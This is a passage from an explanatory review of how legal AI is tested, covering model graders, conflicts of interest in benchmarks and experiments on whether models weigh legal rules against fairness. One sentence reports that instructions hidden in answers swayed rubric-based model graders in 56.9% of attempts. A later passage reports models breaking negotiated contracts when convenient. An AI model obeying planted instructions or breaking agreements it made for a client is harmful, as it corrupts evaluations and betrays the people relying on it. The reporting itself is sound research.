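Time limits also matter. The Stanford professors spent about three minutes on an answer, while the lawyers had two weeks to return all their answers. The lawyers still lost points for brevity. Vals AI notes that their shorter, more direct answers may have left out elements the law firms expected, though the lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI products did. An expert with a few hours and a copy of the grading criteria might well have beaten both.

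The study compared AI with lawyers who could use any research tool that didn't rely on generative AI. The lawyers could not ask follow-up questions, which probably hurt them more than it hurt the software, because a good lawyer would ask the tenant to find the printed notice before giving an opinion. Even so, they did better than the AI on four of the ten question types. Vals AI attributes this to their understanding of context and their ability to draw conclusions from several sources.

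Tools matter at least as much for models. When Drozdov and colleagues took away the search tools and allowed only one attempt, Claude Opus 4.8's share of the available points fell from 85.4% to 63.0%, and its all-pass rate fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. That 22-point drop in partial credit is more than twice the AI products' largest lead over the lawyers in the 2025 report. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but a change of tools could plausibly move a model from scoring above lawyers to scoring below them.

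### When a model does the grading

Many researchers replace experts with a model grader, a language model that scores other models' answers. In the Polish exam study, the commission failed all three judgments, but a model grader gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, even though it had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. In the Stanford study, by contrast, the model grader agreed with the majority of professors as often as the most typical professor did.

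The tasks may explain the difference. The Stanford grader chose the better of two short answers, while the Polish one had to recognize that a long, professional-looking judgment cited articles that didn't exist or didn't apply, and fail it for that reason. A grader that is too generous can still rank answers correctly, so it can be used for a leaderboard but not to decide who passes.

Model graders can also have trouble choosing between answers. Nagl reports that in JudgmentBench, by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.4's rankings correlated with the attorneys' at only 0.38 when it compared answers in pairs and 0.20 when it used a rubric. JudgmentBench drew on commercial practice rather than first-year contracts, so success on one kind of legal question may not carry over to another.

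Posner and several colleagues tested how well language models grade American law school exams. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, the idea came after ChatGPT, with little guidance, graded Posner's contracts exam much as he had. The larger study covered 205 student exams from four courses. According to Nagl, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at 0.66 to 0.80 with only a basic prompt, and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric. Where the model and the professors disagreed most, the researchers found mistakes by both.

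Nagl points out that even a grader whose scores correlate perfectly with the professor's could give every student three points too many. The professor's grade is also an uncertain standard. "There isn't an objective grade," Posner said, only a range of reasonable ones. When 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts from a German practice exam, the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

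Task-specific guidance seems to help most. Nagl describes a study in which GPT-5 graded German exams with and without a sample solution and grading scheme. These materials raised its agreement with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the same materials made GPT-5.1's grades less accurate.

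A grader guided by the majority view can also be unfair to a reasonable minority. In a study of Thai bar exam essays, three examiners disagreed about how to score answers that the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 model graders, 22 gave scores within or near the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible. A model that graded opinions on the tenant's appeal this way could penalize the reasoning of the 40 judges who would have dismissed the appeal.

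In tests outside law, instructions hidden in an answer influenced rubric-based model graders in 56.9% of attempts. Nagl concludes that model graders with expert rubrics are ready to compare models and give students practice feedback, but not to grade exams for credit unless an examiner reads every script.

### How often a grader could agree with an expert

Experts disagree with each other, which limits how often any grader can agree with them. Two Stanford professors who compared the same answers to a policy question made the same choice 77% of the time. Suppose each has the same probability *p* of picking the answer that most professors would pick, and that they choose independently. They agree if both pick that answer or both pick the other one:

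p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77

The solution above one half is *p* ≈ 0.87. A perfect grader, which always picked the majority's answer, would therefore agree with an individual professor about 87% of the time, and any other strategy would agree less often.

Even 87% may be too high, because some pairs of answers are harder to judge than others. If the professors always agreed on 54% of the pairs and were evenly split on the rest, two of them would agree 77% of the time (54% plus half of the remaining 46%), but no grader could agree with an individual professor more often than that. The true limit lies between 77% and 87%. For hypotheticals, on which professors agreed 65% of the time, the same equation gives a limit of at most 77%.

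A grader's score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts agree with each other. Chen and colleagues' grader agreed with individual experts on 79.36% of the criteria, but Nagl lists no figure for agreement between the experts. If they agreed 70% of the time, the highest rate at which a grader could match individual experts would be about 82%, so this grader would be close to the best possible score. If they agreed 95% of the time, that limit would be about 97%, and the grader would be making many avoidable mistakes.

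A grader can agree more often with a panel's majority than with a single expert, because individual quirks partly cancel out in the majority. This can make the grader look better than the experts when its agreement with the majority is compared with their agreement with each other. Drozdov and colleagues checked their grader, GPT-5.4, on 341 criteria. It agreed with the majority of three attorneys 87.4% of the time, while pairs of attorneys agreed 83.4% of the time. They concluded that the grader exceeded the human baseline, but Nagl objects that the two rates are not directly comparable.

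If pairs of attorneys agree 83.4% of the time, each attorney must agree with the three-attorney majority about 92% of the time on average, partly because each attorney's own vote counts toward that majority. A fairer comparison for GPT-5.4 is a fourth attorney from outside the panel, who would agree with the majority about 89% of the time under the same assumptions as before. GPT-5.4's 87.4% is roughly the same. That is good enough for a benchmark, but it doesn't show that the model grades better than attorneys do.

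### Who pays for the tests and controls them

Whoever runs a test chooses its questions, scoring and baseline, and may have an interest in the result. In *There is no free benchmark* (July 2026), Guha, Zhang and colleagues argue that the organizations with enough money and access to run public benchmarks for legal AI tend to have conflicts of interest, while the independent ones lack money or expertise.

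AI vendors know their systems and can afford to test them, but they also want to sell them. An academic study found that a Thomson Reuters research tool gave answers with invented or false content to 33% of the study's questions. The company replied that its own tests showed an error rate of about 10%. The two tests may have differed because they used different questions, but outsiders can't tell because they don't know how the company built its test. Another company, Paxton AI, advertised accuracy above 94% on a task so easy that very simple software gets nearly everything right.

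Law firms know what lawyers need from AI, but they compete with each other, so a firm that discovers which tool works best has a reason not to share the finding. Academics are more independent, but they often can't access commercial products, and publishers usually expect them to release their test questions, which developers can then train on. Governments could act in the public interest, but Guha and colleagues think most lack the technical skill.

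The tests in this section have some of these problems. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before it publishes results, and at least one major vendor took part in the 2025 research study but didn't want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). The published AI scores therefore come only from vendors that agreed to publication, which could make AI look better than it was. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

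LexRubric has a different conflict of interest. Two of its authors work at Alibaba, which makes the model used as the grader and two of the three highest-scoring models. Several of its authors also helped develop LegalOne-8B, the highest-ranked specialist legal model. Chen and colleagues checked the ranking with graders from three other companies, and it barely changed, so favoritism by the grader probably isn't a major problem. But that check can't rule out bias in the choice of questions or criteria.

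Drozdov and colleagues released only five of their 413 questions. This makes it harder for developers to train models on the test, but it also prevents outside lawyers from checking whether the other 408 answers are right.

With a large budget, Guha and colleagues would have an independent body regularly test legal AI on private questions, as the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology has done for face recognition since 1994. With less money, they would form a consortium in which public bodies choose the tasks, academics design the tests, and law firms supply legal expertise and funding. With very little, they would give researchers grants to test the tools that people without lawyers use. Even that would take a lot of work. In eviction law, for example, the correct answer can differ between counties and change when the law does, so a full test might need new questions for every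 county, every year. But a large firm can at least try out a product before buying it, while a tenant with a deadline has no practical way to check a chatbot's advice.

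## Whether models weigh legal rules against fairness

Researchers have used controlled experiments to study cases in which the law supports one outcome and sympathy or fairness supports another, because such experiments don't need a known correct answer. Models have mostly followed the law more closely than people have. Whether that makes them better or worse at judging depends on what the law required in each case and why the human judges departed from it.

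### A war crimes appeal

The best-known of these experiments was first run on human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had 31 U.S. federal judges decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Each judge read one of four versions of the file and decided whether to affirm the trial court's decision. Across the versions, the defendant appeared either sympathetic or unsympathetic, for legally irrelevant reasons, and a precedent either supported the decision or went against it.

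The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but judges affirmed 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other. Law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendants' character.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making?* (2024) reports that 91 students from elite American law schools did the opposite with the same case. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran then gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which decided much as the students had.

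| Who decided | Influence of the precedent | Influence of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | None detectable | 45 percentage points |
| 91 law students | Strong | None detectable |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None detectable |

The judges' figure comes from a small sample. With about 15 judges for each defendant, a 45-point difference is roughly seven votes. The finding that precedent did not affect the judges has better support. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann 2021) reports a larger experiment, with 299 judges in seven countries, that also found no effect of precedent. But Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent in the original case as weak, and a judge can have good reasons to give a weak precedent little weight. GPT-4o may have deferred to it too much.

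The judges' written reasons don't mention the defendant's character, which fits Posner's "official story". A model trained on opinions like these would learn that precedent decides such appeals and that the defendant's character doesn't matter.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it to consider sympathy. Its answers mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant. The January 2025 version of the paper reports "little success" with these prompts, and the October revision reports none.

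*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, which Anthropic's Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, summarizes the study and infers that GPT-4o's formalism is "deeply embedded in its architecture". A handful of failed prompts can't establish that. GPT-4o was also right that the defendant's character was legally irrelevant to the appeal. Its responses therefore show that it can disregard a factor the law excludes, but they don't show how it would treat a factor the law allows.

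### A car accident under a rule and under a standard

Posner and Saran's next paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), comes closer to testing this, because in half of its cases the law is a standard. The human results again come from an earlier experiment, Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), which gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. The judges had to choose which state's law applied, which could determine whether damages were capped.

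Some judges decided the case as a Wyoming court, under a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Others decided it as a South Dakota court, under a standard that the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute applies. When both parties live in the same state, courts using this standard often prefer that state's law on damages, so moving the case from Wyoming to South Dakota reverses the expected answer. Klerman and Spamann also varied where the accident happened and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, producing eight versions.

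GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct outcome every time, under both the rule and the standard. Older models reportedly did worse. About 32 of the 61 judges (52%) reportedly chose the correct outcome. The University of Chicago Law School describes the judges in milder terms, as inconsistent and occasionally mistaken about the facts or the law.

A score of 52% looks like guessing, but very different ways of deciding would produce about the same number if the versions were evenly distributed:

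| How the judge decides | Correct in Wyoming | Correct in South Dakota | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always applies the law of the place of the accident | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always awards full compensation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Some evidence supports the explanations in the top two rows. In a summary for a blog post by Lutzi (2023), also titled *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann say that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to apply the older rule about the place of the accident instead. They also found some bias toward plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard. In a 2021 version of the paper, they reported that many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap.

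Whether these departures were errors or uses of discretion depends on which court the judge was in. Wyoming's rule leaves nothing to weigh, so a judge there who applied the wrong state's law either made a mistake or chose to soften the rule. In South Dakota, a judge could sincerely think the place of the accident mattered more than where the parties lived. Posner and Saran count both as errors, following Klerman and Spamann's definition, but they acknowledge that departures "may not always reflect true lawlessness" when the law gives judges discretion.

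If discretion explained most of the departures, the judges should have followed the law much more often in Wyoming than in South Dakota. They did follow it more often there, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only about 30 judges in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference. Still, the evidence suggests that a good part of the judges' 48% departure rate did not come from discretion that South Dakota law allows.

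"Correct" also means less under the standard than under the rule, because it means only that the answer matches what most lawyers would expect from "most significant relationship". Courts have applied that phrase to many car accidents, so there is a conventional answer for facts like these, and GPT-5 evidently finds it. There may be no conventional answer to whether a clerk's mistake is "good cause", in which case a perfect score would be impossible to define.

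The conditions also favored the models. Federal judges normally have law clerks to research a question like this. The experiment had been public for years before GPT-5's release, so the model's training data may have included a description of it.

The car accident experiment also weakens the suggestion from the earlier war crimes appeal that judges departed from the law out of sympathy. Klerman and Spamann found no sign that judges in the car accident case favored the more sympathetic party, and their experiment had twice as many judges. Models followed the law more closely than judges in both experiments.

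### Law or justice, depending on the instruction

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested how models decide short cases in which following the legal rule conflicts with doing justice. Their six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions in total, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and with legal professionals, including judges.

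People balanced law against justice, but the models did not. When Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and the reasons they gave. When told to decide based on justice, they disregarded the legal rules.

If the tenant's appeal could be anywhere from two days to a year late, someone who balances law and fairness would probably excuse two days and refuse a year. Between those, the decision would depend on how badly she was misled and what she stood to lose. A model that showed an extreme form of the behavior Katz and Zamir describe would dismiss every appeal under one instruction and allow every appeal, even one a year late, under the other.

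The models can recognize what is fair, since they act on it when asked to. They seem to treat the instruction as a choice between law and fairness, while people treat it as a matter of emphasis. A judge told to "follow the law" will usually assume that the law leaves some room for fairness, partly because it often does. Some of the models' apparent rigidity may therefore come from a badly worded instruction. This is still a problem in practice, because a court would have to write some instruction, and two courts that worded it differently could get opposite results for the same tenant from the same model.

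Prompts that asked the models to consider sympathy for the litigant, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less formalist, but they remained far more rigid than people. Posner and Saran tried similar prompts without success, perhaps because the facts in their case were legally irrelevant and GPT-4o's responses described them that way.

Requiring written reasons or supplying precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. The weak effect of precedents is surprising, given how strongly the precedent influenced GPT-4o in the war crimes appeal. The difference may be because the precedent was the main guidance available in that appeal, whereas Katz and Zamir's cases already contained a rule that gave an answer. If so, the models give a clear rule more weight than courts' past applications of it. A tenant's lawyer who found three rulings excusing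 a clerk's error might then find that a model gives them little weight.

### Hardship in contracts

The same pattern appears where the law doesn't require anyone to be strict. Suppose a caterer's kitchen floods the night before a wedding and she can't deliver. The couple may be entitled to damages, but they can waive them or split the loss. Katz's research page, *AI and the Law*, reports that people sometimes waive their rights and even share losses when the other party faces genuine hardship, whereas GPT-4o almost never shared a loss.

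GPT-4o also treated strict enforcement as morally right as well as legally correct. This is harder to defend than its behavior in the war crimes appeal, where the law may require a judge to ignore sympathy. A creditor who never forgives any part of a debt is making a choice, because the law allows leniency. GPT-4o seems to have treated the right to enforce as something close to a duty.

People aren't necessarily right to be lenient, though. Katz and Feldman, in *The Promise and Perils of Empathy in Contracts*, argue that empathy toward a struggling party can reduce litigation, make renegotiation easier and spread losses fairly, but can also encourage inefficient behavior. For example, a caterer who expects forgiveness may not arrange a backup kitchen. Only one model was tested, and OpenAI has since replaced it, so the finding is weak evidence of how current models would advise the couple.

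### Moral dilemmas and the instruction to balance

Katz and Zamir instructed models either to follow the law or to do justice. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) added an instruction to balance the two. It used 41 versions of the trolley problem and similar dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing fewer. In the simplest version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge.

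Legal systems take positions on the question behind trolley problems, which is whether some people may be killed to save others. The German Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the government to shoot down a hijacked aircraft intended for use as a weapon, holding that human dignity rules out trading some lives for others. A utilitarian, who judges an act by its consequences, could think the law was right. The researchers wanted to know whether a model would apply the legal system's position or its own.

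Without any guidance, the GPT models chose the sacrifice in 64% of their answers, compared with an average of 52% for people. Their answers depended only weakly on the details of each dilemma, whereas many people distinguish between pulling a lever and pushing a man. The answers from GPT-4 and o3-mini were further from the human answers than those from GPT-3.5.

The direction of the reported difference between models and humans is plausible, but its stated certainty is far too high. Of the 20,498 answers collected without guidance, 60% came from GPT-3.5, the oldest model, and only 5% from o3-mini. The researchers counted refusals as decisions not to intervene, which lowered the models' average. Their significance test appears to count the human result for each dilemma once for every answer a model gave, as if thousands of separate people had responded. There were only 41 dilemmas, and part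 of the human data came from a website that presents trolley problems as a game.

The results for the different instructions are more useful. The researchers told the models to treat dignity as an absolute limit, to save as many lives as possible, or to treat dignity as important but weigh it against the number of lives saved.

| Model | How it responded |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Followed the instructions to some extent, but often refused to decide |
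| GPT-4 | Remained utilitarian and largely ignored the absolute limit |
| o3-mini | Respected the absolute limit, but would not balance when told to |

Across all three models, the share of answers that chose the sacrifice fell to 29% when dignity was absolute. This overstates the models' obedience, because GPT-3.5 supplied two-thirds of the answers and its refusals again counted as not intervening.

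GPT-4 went on counting lives after the instruction described dignity as an absolute limit. A formalist would have stopped at that limit, so the label doesn't fit GPT-4's behavior. The instruction described a principle, not a statute or a precedent, which may be why GPT-4 gave it less weight than GPT-4o gave the precedent in the war crimes appeal. A German judge who explained the constitution to GPT-4 and asked for advice on such a case would still have received the answer that the constitution forbids.

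Engel and colleagues' result for o3-mini matches Katz and Zamir's more closely. The model could either apply a strict limit or maximize lives, but it did not reach a position in between. This matters for the tenant because "good cause" is an instruction from a legislature or a court to balance. However, all three models are old, and balancing lives is harder than balancing a two-day delay against a landlord's reliance on a judgment.

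### Models released in 2026

The most recent evidence comes from real criminal cases. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, collected 256 concluded cases from 18 countries, with recordings, images and documents. Law professors and practicing lawyers wrote three judgments for each case:

- **The court's judgment.** What the court actually decided.
- **Rigid.** Applies the matching statute to the facts, regardless of the circumstances.
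- **Ungrounded.** Argues from the story of the case on legal grounds that the record doesn't support.

A model receives the evidence, the possible statutes and comparable precedents, then decides the charge, the outcome and the sentence. Software records which of the three judgments its decision is closest to, using this distance:

distance = a × (1 if the type of outcome differs, otherwise 0) + b × |log(1 + s₁) − log(1 + s₂)| ÷ log(1 + longest sentence)

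Here *s₁* and *s₂* are the two sentences, and *a* and *b* set how much each part counts. The logarithm makes the difference between one year and two count for more than the difference between 20 years and 21. The paper gives percentages for 128 test cases, which correspond to these numbers of cases:

| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to rigid | Closest to ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
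| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The four commercial models still lean toward formalism when they miss, with 39 of their 53 misses closest to the rigid judgment. But they missed only about one case in ten, and GPT-5.6's apparent leaning is based on eight cases. The three open models more often erred in the other direction, by relying on grounds that the record didn't support. This suggests that not all language models tend toward rigidity.

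These results look much better for models than Katz and Zamir's, but the two studies measured different things. JusticeAxis compares a model's outcome with that of a court that has already weighed legal rules against fairness. It doesn't change one circumstance at a time, so it can't show that the model responded to the same considerations as the court. The comparison also doesn't cover the reasoning.

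GPT-5.6 gave exactly the same sentence as the court in 85% of the cases, a surprisingly high rate given that judges usually have some latitude in these decisions. The precedents in the file may have pointed to a particular sentence, or the model may have recognized some cases, since courts and agencies had made the recordings public. Tu and colleagues replaced the participants' names and withheld the outcomes, which makes recognition less likely but still possible. They report no scores for other judges given the same files, so it's unclear how often a human would have matched the court.

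They also built software that gives a model notes on what courts have done in similar circumstances and helps it establish the facts. With this software, Qwen3.8-27B came closest to the court in 109 cases, up from 70 without it. Removing the notes raised the rigid misses from 12 to 14 and the ungrounded ones from 7 to 9, which doesn't support their claim that misses drift toward the rigid judgment without the notes. Replacing the audio with a written description had a larger effect, lowering the average score by 24 points. Most experiments on law and fairness give models only a typed summary, which may leave out some of what a judge in the courtroom would respond to.

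Outside law, newer models can apply strict standards of fairness. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) asked people and models whether shares of a divided resource were acceptable. About half the time, people accepted a share that met only a relaxed guarantee of fairness. Most models accepted such shares far less often, and the models with the most advanced reasoning almost never did. They tended to require either a proportional share or a division in which nobody preferred someone else's share.

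If this carries over to law, telling a model to be fair may replace a legal rule with a mathematical one. That would help explain why Katz and Zamir's models set the law aside so completely when told to do justice. But a model deciding a late appeal might have less of a formula to rely on, because fairness has no neat definition there as it does in dividing resources.

Sympathy can affect models too. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including two versions of GPT-5, for the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to see people as more moral because someone has wronged them. The models showed this effect more strongly than people did, but they showed less of a halo effect, in which one good quality improves the impression of everything else about a person. Although GPT-5 had a perfect record in the car accident case, sympathy may still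 affect its view of a person without changing its answer to a technical question about which state's law applies.

### Whether formalism is a fault

The formalist hope for laws so clear that a machine could apply them without bias is much older than language models. *The Law of Conservation of Judgment*, a 2024 post by Surden and a coauthor, traces it to Jeremy Bentham. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* lists fidelity among the things people want from a judge, meaning that she applies the law whether or not she likes the outcome.

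The war crimes appeal gives formalists a good example. Judges treated two defendants with the same legal case differently because of qualities that the law regards as irrelevant. An unlikable defendant would have good reason to prefer GPT-4o, because the judges' written reasons didn't mention those qualities and would have left the defendant nothing to point to on a further appeal.

Predictability is valuable too, but it is not the same as accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model it tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did, and suggests that models can therefore sentence more accurately. If three judges would give an offender two, four and six years, their sentences are on average 1.3 years from the mean of four, while a model that gives four and a half years is only half a year away. The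 model would be closer to the average even if the judge who chose two years had noticed something important that the others missed.

Posner and Saran think the judges' apparent weakness is a strength. In a passage quoted by Norton, a U.S. bankruptcy judge, they write that human judges can set a rule aside when applying it would produce a bad moral, social or policy outcome. They add that GPT-4o decided much as students did, so unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o must be the worse judge.

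The comparison with students is weak because students can be worse judges overall and still be better at ignoring whether a defendant is likable. The experiment also does not show that experience taught the judges to depart from precedent wisely. That would require evidence that their departures led to better outcomes, and treating likable defendants differently from unlikable ones is unlikely to be an improvement.

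A better argument against formalism is that it has nothing to apply in some cases. A paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) argues that nobody can reduce judgment to computation where the values behind the law are in dispute. Its examples include facts that the law never anticipated and settled facts that could fall on either side of a legal standard. The tenant's appeal is an example of the second kind.

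In such a case, the law itself requires considering what is fair to both parties. A model that ignored fairness would be misreading the standard, and even a formalist should object. If the deadline had no exception, as in *Bowles*, the same model would be doing what the Supreme Court majority did, and any objection would have to be to the deadline itself. The experiments in which sympathy was legally irrelevant therefore give little reason to distrust models to apply standards. Katz and Zamir's results give more reason, to the extent that their cases left room for justice and the models still did not consider it.

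Some scholars think that judging well takes qualities a model can't have. Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026) presents an ideal of judging, based on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's work, that requires certain human virtues as well as legal knowledge. A formalist can reply that litigants get whichever judge the court assigns, not an ideal one, and some judges have more of these virtues than others.

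Ordinary judges may also be less flexible than either side assumes. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined bail hearings for minor offenses in Harris County, Texas, and found that small formulas could predict most of the judges' decisions. If routine eviction hearings are similar, a human judge may also be rigid with the tenant. But a formula that predicts most decisions can still miss unusual ones, such as the case of a tenant whom the court itself misinformed.

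Katz proposes judging AI decisions partly by their bias and partly by their sensitivity. Sensitivity is whether a decision changes with legally relevant facts, and bias is whether it changes with irrelevant ones. An experiment on the tenant's appeal could vary both the clerk's mistake and how likable the tenant is. A good judge would respond only to the mistake. The war crimes judges seem to have been swayed by something much like likability, while Katz and Zamir's models, told to follow the law, might well have ignored the mistake.

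## Whether models reach consistent judgments on open-ended standards

A judge deciding whether a clerk's mistake is good cause has to rely on some idea of fairness, and so does a model. If a model excused the tenant's late appeal, her landlord could reasonably ask whose idea of fairness it applied and whether another model would have applied the same one. The landlord might also wonder whether the model would have answered differently if the court had worded the question another way, or if the tenant had been a man.

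### Advice on breaking a contract

Suppose a supplier has promised a machine to a customer, and a second buyer offers $3,000 more for it. If the supplier breaks the contract, the customer must pay $2,000 extra for a similar machine. A court would normally award expectation damages, the sum that puts the customer where they would have been if the supplier had delivered. The supplier would pay $2,000 in damages and still gain $1,000, and the customer would lose nothing, at least on paper. Legal economists call this an efficient breach.

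Lawyers have long disagreed about whether it is wrong to break a contract deliberately and pay damages. Oliver Wendell Holmes held that the duty to keep a contract meant only that you would have to pay damages if you didn't. The judge Richard Posner called a contract "an option to perform or pay". The philosopher Seana Shiffrin objects that someone who deliberately breaks a promise takes over a decision that belonged to the other party, and that damages alone cannot put this right. A lawyer can hold either view and still give competent advice.

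Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, put this choice to five leading models and collected 158,388 decisions. In each case, a more profitable opportunity had appeared and damages could fully compensate the other side. They also tested what happened when the contract had a liquidated damages clause, which fixes in advance what a party must pay for breaking it, and when the prompt told the model to act as the client's attorney. In an article for Vanderbilt Law School, Rizner gives these results for three of the models:

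| Model | Advised breach at baseline | Effect of a liquidated damages clause | Effect of the attorney prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | No room to rise | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | +19.3 points | −21.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | +18.1 points | +24.4 points |

Arithmetic doesn't explain the differences, because every model calculated that breaking the contract became profitable at about $2,001, as in the supplier example. Rizner suggests that the models have different "normative guardrails". They may also have interpreted the task differently, with GPT-5 treating it as a question about profit and Claude as a question about what the client ought to do. The attorney prompt made Claude advise breach more readily, which fits that explanation, but it made Gemini do so less readily, perhaps because Gemini associated lawyers with caution.

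A liquidated damages clause raised the rate by an average of 8.9 points across the five models. This effect is easier to defend. Law professor Tess Wilkinson-Ryan found that people also become more willing to break a contract that contains such a clause, and parties who have set damages for breach in advance have at least considered that one might occur.

The attorney prompt is more worrying because it changes nothing about the deal, and a client might never see it. If its effects apply to the baseline rates, this one instruction would raise Claude's rate to about 28% and lower Gemini's to about 50%, shrinking the gap between them from 67 points to 22.

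The scenarios assume full compensation, which real customers often don't get, since they may have to pay their own lawyers and wait years for the money. Always advising breach would be reckless in practice, but the experiment can't show whether GPT-5 would change its advice if compensation were incomplete. Rizner and Krzus published the study through Filevine, a company that sells legal software, and developers have since replaced all three models in the table. The result is therefore better evidence of how much models can differ than of which side any current model takes.

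A model that acts for a client may behave differently from one that only gives advice. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), models negotiated contracts and then acted under them. They tended to break their contracts when it was convenient, even though keeping them would have secured the gains from trade. Prompts that prohibited this, or gave the models a reason to care about future dealings, made breaches less common but often left the models with substantially worse results overall.

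Poor reading of contracts probably doesn't explain these differences. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice as often as chance, and law students and lawyers did only slightly better. Models were right nearly nine times in ten. They had probably learned what each kind of contract usually contains, but they also used the particular document. When they saw only the title of an unusual contract with an artist, their accuracy fell to barely above chance. Unlike the choice between Holmes and Shiffrin, a hidden term has a correct answer, because the parties agreed on it.

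### What counts as reasonable

Much of the law depends on whether someone acted reasonably, and juries of ordinary people often decide. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco asked 500 people and 26 models to put numbers on this standard. The 25 questions included how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home and how many weeks late a building project can reasonably be. Thirteen of them came from an earlier survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia.

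About half of the people gave the reasonable amount, and the rest gave the ideal amount. The models gave only the reasonable amount. Each model answered each question 20 times, for 520 answers per question across all models. The newest model came out in 2025.

Patel and colleagues conclude that models track human judgments fairly well. On construction delays and on how many inappropriate comments a coworker can make before someone should report them, they found no significant difference between people and models. They say that the models' typical answer was never "wildly divergent" from the human one, but that is hard to accept for some of the questions:

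| Question | Median answer, people | Median answer, models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

All five differences favor the government or companies, which Patel and colleagues see as a possible bias. Another possible explanation is that the models were recalling legal rules. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and the models' median answer was also 90 days. Several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice, and nearly all the models answered 24. Patel and colleagues think the models are unlikely to have learned the answers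 from their training data, but for these two questions they may well have. Recall doesn't explain the difference on safety spending, where no such rule exists.

If the models were recalling rules, they were treating a standard as a rule. A lawyer might prefer 90 days because it matches the statute, but a jury is supposed to decide what is reasonable independently of what the government is usually allowed to do.

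The models were worse at reproducing the spread of human opinion. On 20 of the 25 questions, the variation in their answers differed significantly from the variation in people's. Patel and colleagues describe models as more uniform than people, which was true on 13 of the 22 questions for which they report how far a typical answer was from the median. People's answers were closer together on five, and the two tied on four. People typically differed from their median by $75 on the price of a permit to demonstrate in a park, while most models said $50. On detention before removal, though, the typical distance from the median was eight days for people and 60 for models.

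An average can hide disagreement. If half of a jury pool thinks a landlord should give two hours' notice and half thinks 46, the average is 24 hours, but nobody in the pool holds that view. A model that always answers 24 would match the average but would not show a tenant that her jury could go either way.

Patel and colleagues also found that the models' answers were closer to those of men, white people, people over 45 and people with degrees. The differences were small. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of answers, the models scored about 0.71 with graduates and 0.69 with people with less education. The statistical tests drew on thousands of simulated pairings, so they could detect differences too small to matter in a real case.

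### Ordinary meaning and the wording of the question

Many American judges read statutes and contracts by their ordinary meaning, which is what ordinary speakers would take the words to mean. Language models seem well suited to this task because they have learned from an enormous amount of ordinary writing. Judge Kevin Newsom suggested this in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, which the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in May 2024.

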